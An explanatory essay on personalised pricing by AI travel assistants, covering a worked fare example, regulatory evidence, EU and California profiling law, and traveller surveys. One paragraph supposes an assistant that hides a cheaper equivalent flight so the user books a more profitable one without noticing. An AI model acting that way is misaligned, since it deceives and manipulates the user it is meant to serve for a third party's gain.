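An assistant that works only for the traveller uses v, the value of an hour to them, to find the best flight, but a seller can use it to set the price. Suppose flight A costs $370 and takes 5 hours, flight B costs $290 and takes 7 hours, and a traveller values an hour at $60. The two hours A saves are worth $120 to them, so they would pay up to $410 for A, which is $120 more than B costs. At $370, they come out $40 ahead. A seller who knows v could charge $405 for A, and the traveller would still book it but gain only $5.

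Personal prices can also help some customers. Someone who values an hour at $20 would pay at most $330 for A, so at $370 they take B. If A would otherwise fly with empty seats, an airline that sells both flights could offer it to them for $325, and both sides would be better off. The balance of gains and losses depends on how many customers of each kind there are and how much competition the seller faces.

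A seller can profit from a user model without changing any prices. It could omit a $340 flight that is as fast as flight A because A earns the seller more. The traveller would book A and seem satisfied, and nothing in the record would look wrong.

This kind of pricing also gives travellers a reason to hide their preferences. When A is priced at $405, booking B instead leaves the $60-an-hour traveller only $5 worse off. If that persuades the seller to return A's price to $370, the traveller saves $35 on the next trip. The models used to learn from bookings assume that people choose what suits them at the time, so a traveller who books strategically will also mislead an honest assistant.

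### Evidence and rules on personalised prices

There is stronger evidence that companies can set prices using personal data than that airlines do so. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published early findings from a study of companies that sell pricing tools. These companies had worked with at least 250 clients, and their tools could target prices or offers using details such as a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. Many of the examples were hypothetical, and the findings didn't measure how often customers paid different prices as a result.

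In July 2025, the president of Delta Air Lines told investors that AI from Fetcherr was helping to set about 3% of the airline's domestic fares and that Delta aimed to reach 20% by the end of the year. After US senators objected, Delta replied that it had never used, tested or planned any product that sets individual prices based on personal data. Airlines changed fares with demand long before they used AI, so a fare that changes between two searches isn't evidence of a personal price.

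Prices that differ between customers at the same moment may not be based on personal data. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative reported that volunteers buying the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart saw prices that differed by up to 23%. Instacart said the variation came from random tests that used no personal data, and it soon ended them. To detect personal pricing, a researcher would have to show that the price differences depend on what the seller knows about each customer.

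Rules on personalised pricing mostly require disclosure, and they have gaps for flights. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This may not apply to air fares, because a 1978 federal law stops states from regulating airline prices. In the EU, the Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to say when automated decision-making has personalised a price, but it exempts passenger transport, so the requirement covers hotel rooms but not flights.

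### What the law requires for inferred profiles

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, preferences or behaviour. Estimating what a particular client would pay to save an hour fits this definition. The client can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. The EU's data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that the rights of access and correction apply to the profile as well as the data behind it.

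When a client states one amount but their bookings imply another, it is less clear what it means to correct the estimate, because neither number is necessarily wrong.

A client can object to profiling, and a company must always stop if the profiling is for direct marketing. A separate rule restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A shortlist of flights probably has no such effect, but regulators say personalised prices could if they were high enough to keep someone from using a service. Stricter conditions apply to data that reveal health or religion. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these conditions also cover data from which someone could deduce such a trait, so requests for wheelchair assistance or kosher meals need more care than a preference for aisle seats.

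The European data protection regulation also lets travellers move data they have provided from one service to another. Guidelines from the same regulators extend this to observed data such as search history, but not to a company's inferences. A traveller could therefore take their bookings to a new assistant, but not the old assistant's estimate of v. The Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms, which have included Booking.com since 2024, to give users, and third parties that users authorise, continuous access to the data that users generate. It is uncertain whether this data includes every hotel the traveller was shown, the information a new assistant would most need to interpret the old bookings.

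California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see inferences a company generated internally, although the company need not reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm. The right to deletion is narrower, covering only information the company collected from the consumer, so it may not cover inferences the company made itself.

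### What travellers say they want

In Booking.com's Global AI Sentiment Report, a 2025 survey of more than 37,000 people in 33 markets, 89% wanted to use AI in planning future travel. The company quotes this figure in *Booking.com Debuts Agentic AI Innovations*, an announcement of its own AI tools. The Japanese trade news site Travel Voice (2026) reports the 89% alongside a figure of only 6% who fully trust AI. Booking.com has a commercial interest in the survey's results, and "using AI" could mean anything from checking opening hours to letting an agent pay.

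Euronews' *What do travellers want from AI?* (2026) reports on a study in which 44% of travellers were comfortable letting AI plan their holidays, and people were more interested in help with room rates than in personalised itineraries. These are stated preferences, and people may behave differently once an assistant saves them an evening of searching. But if they mainly want to know when a room they have already picked gets cheaper, an assistant can tell them without a model of their tastes.
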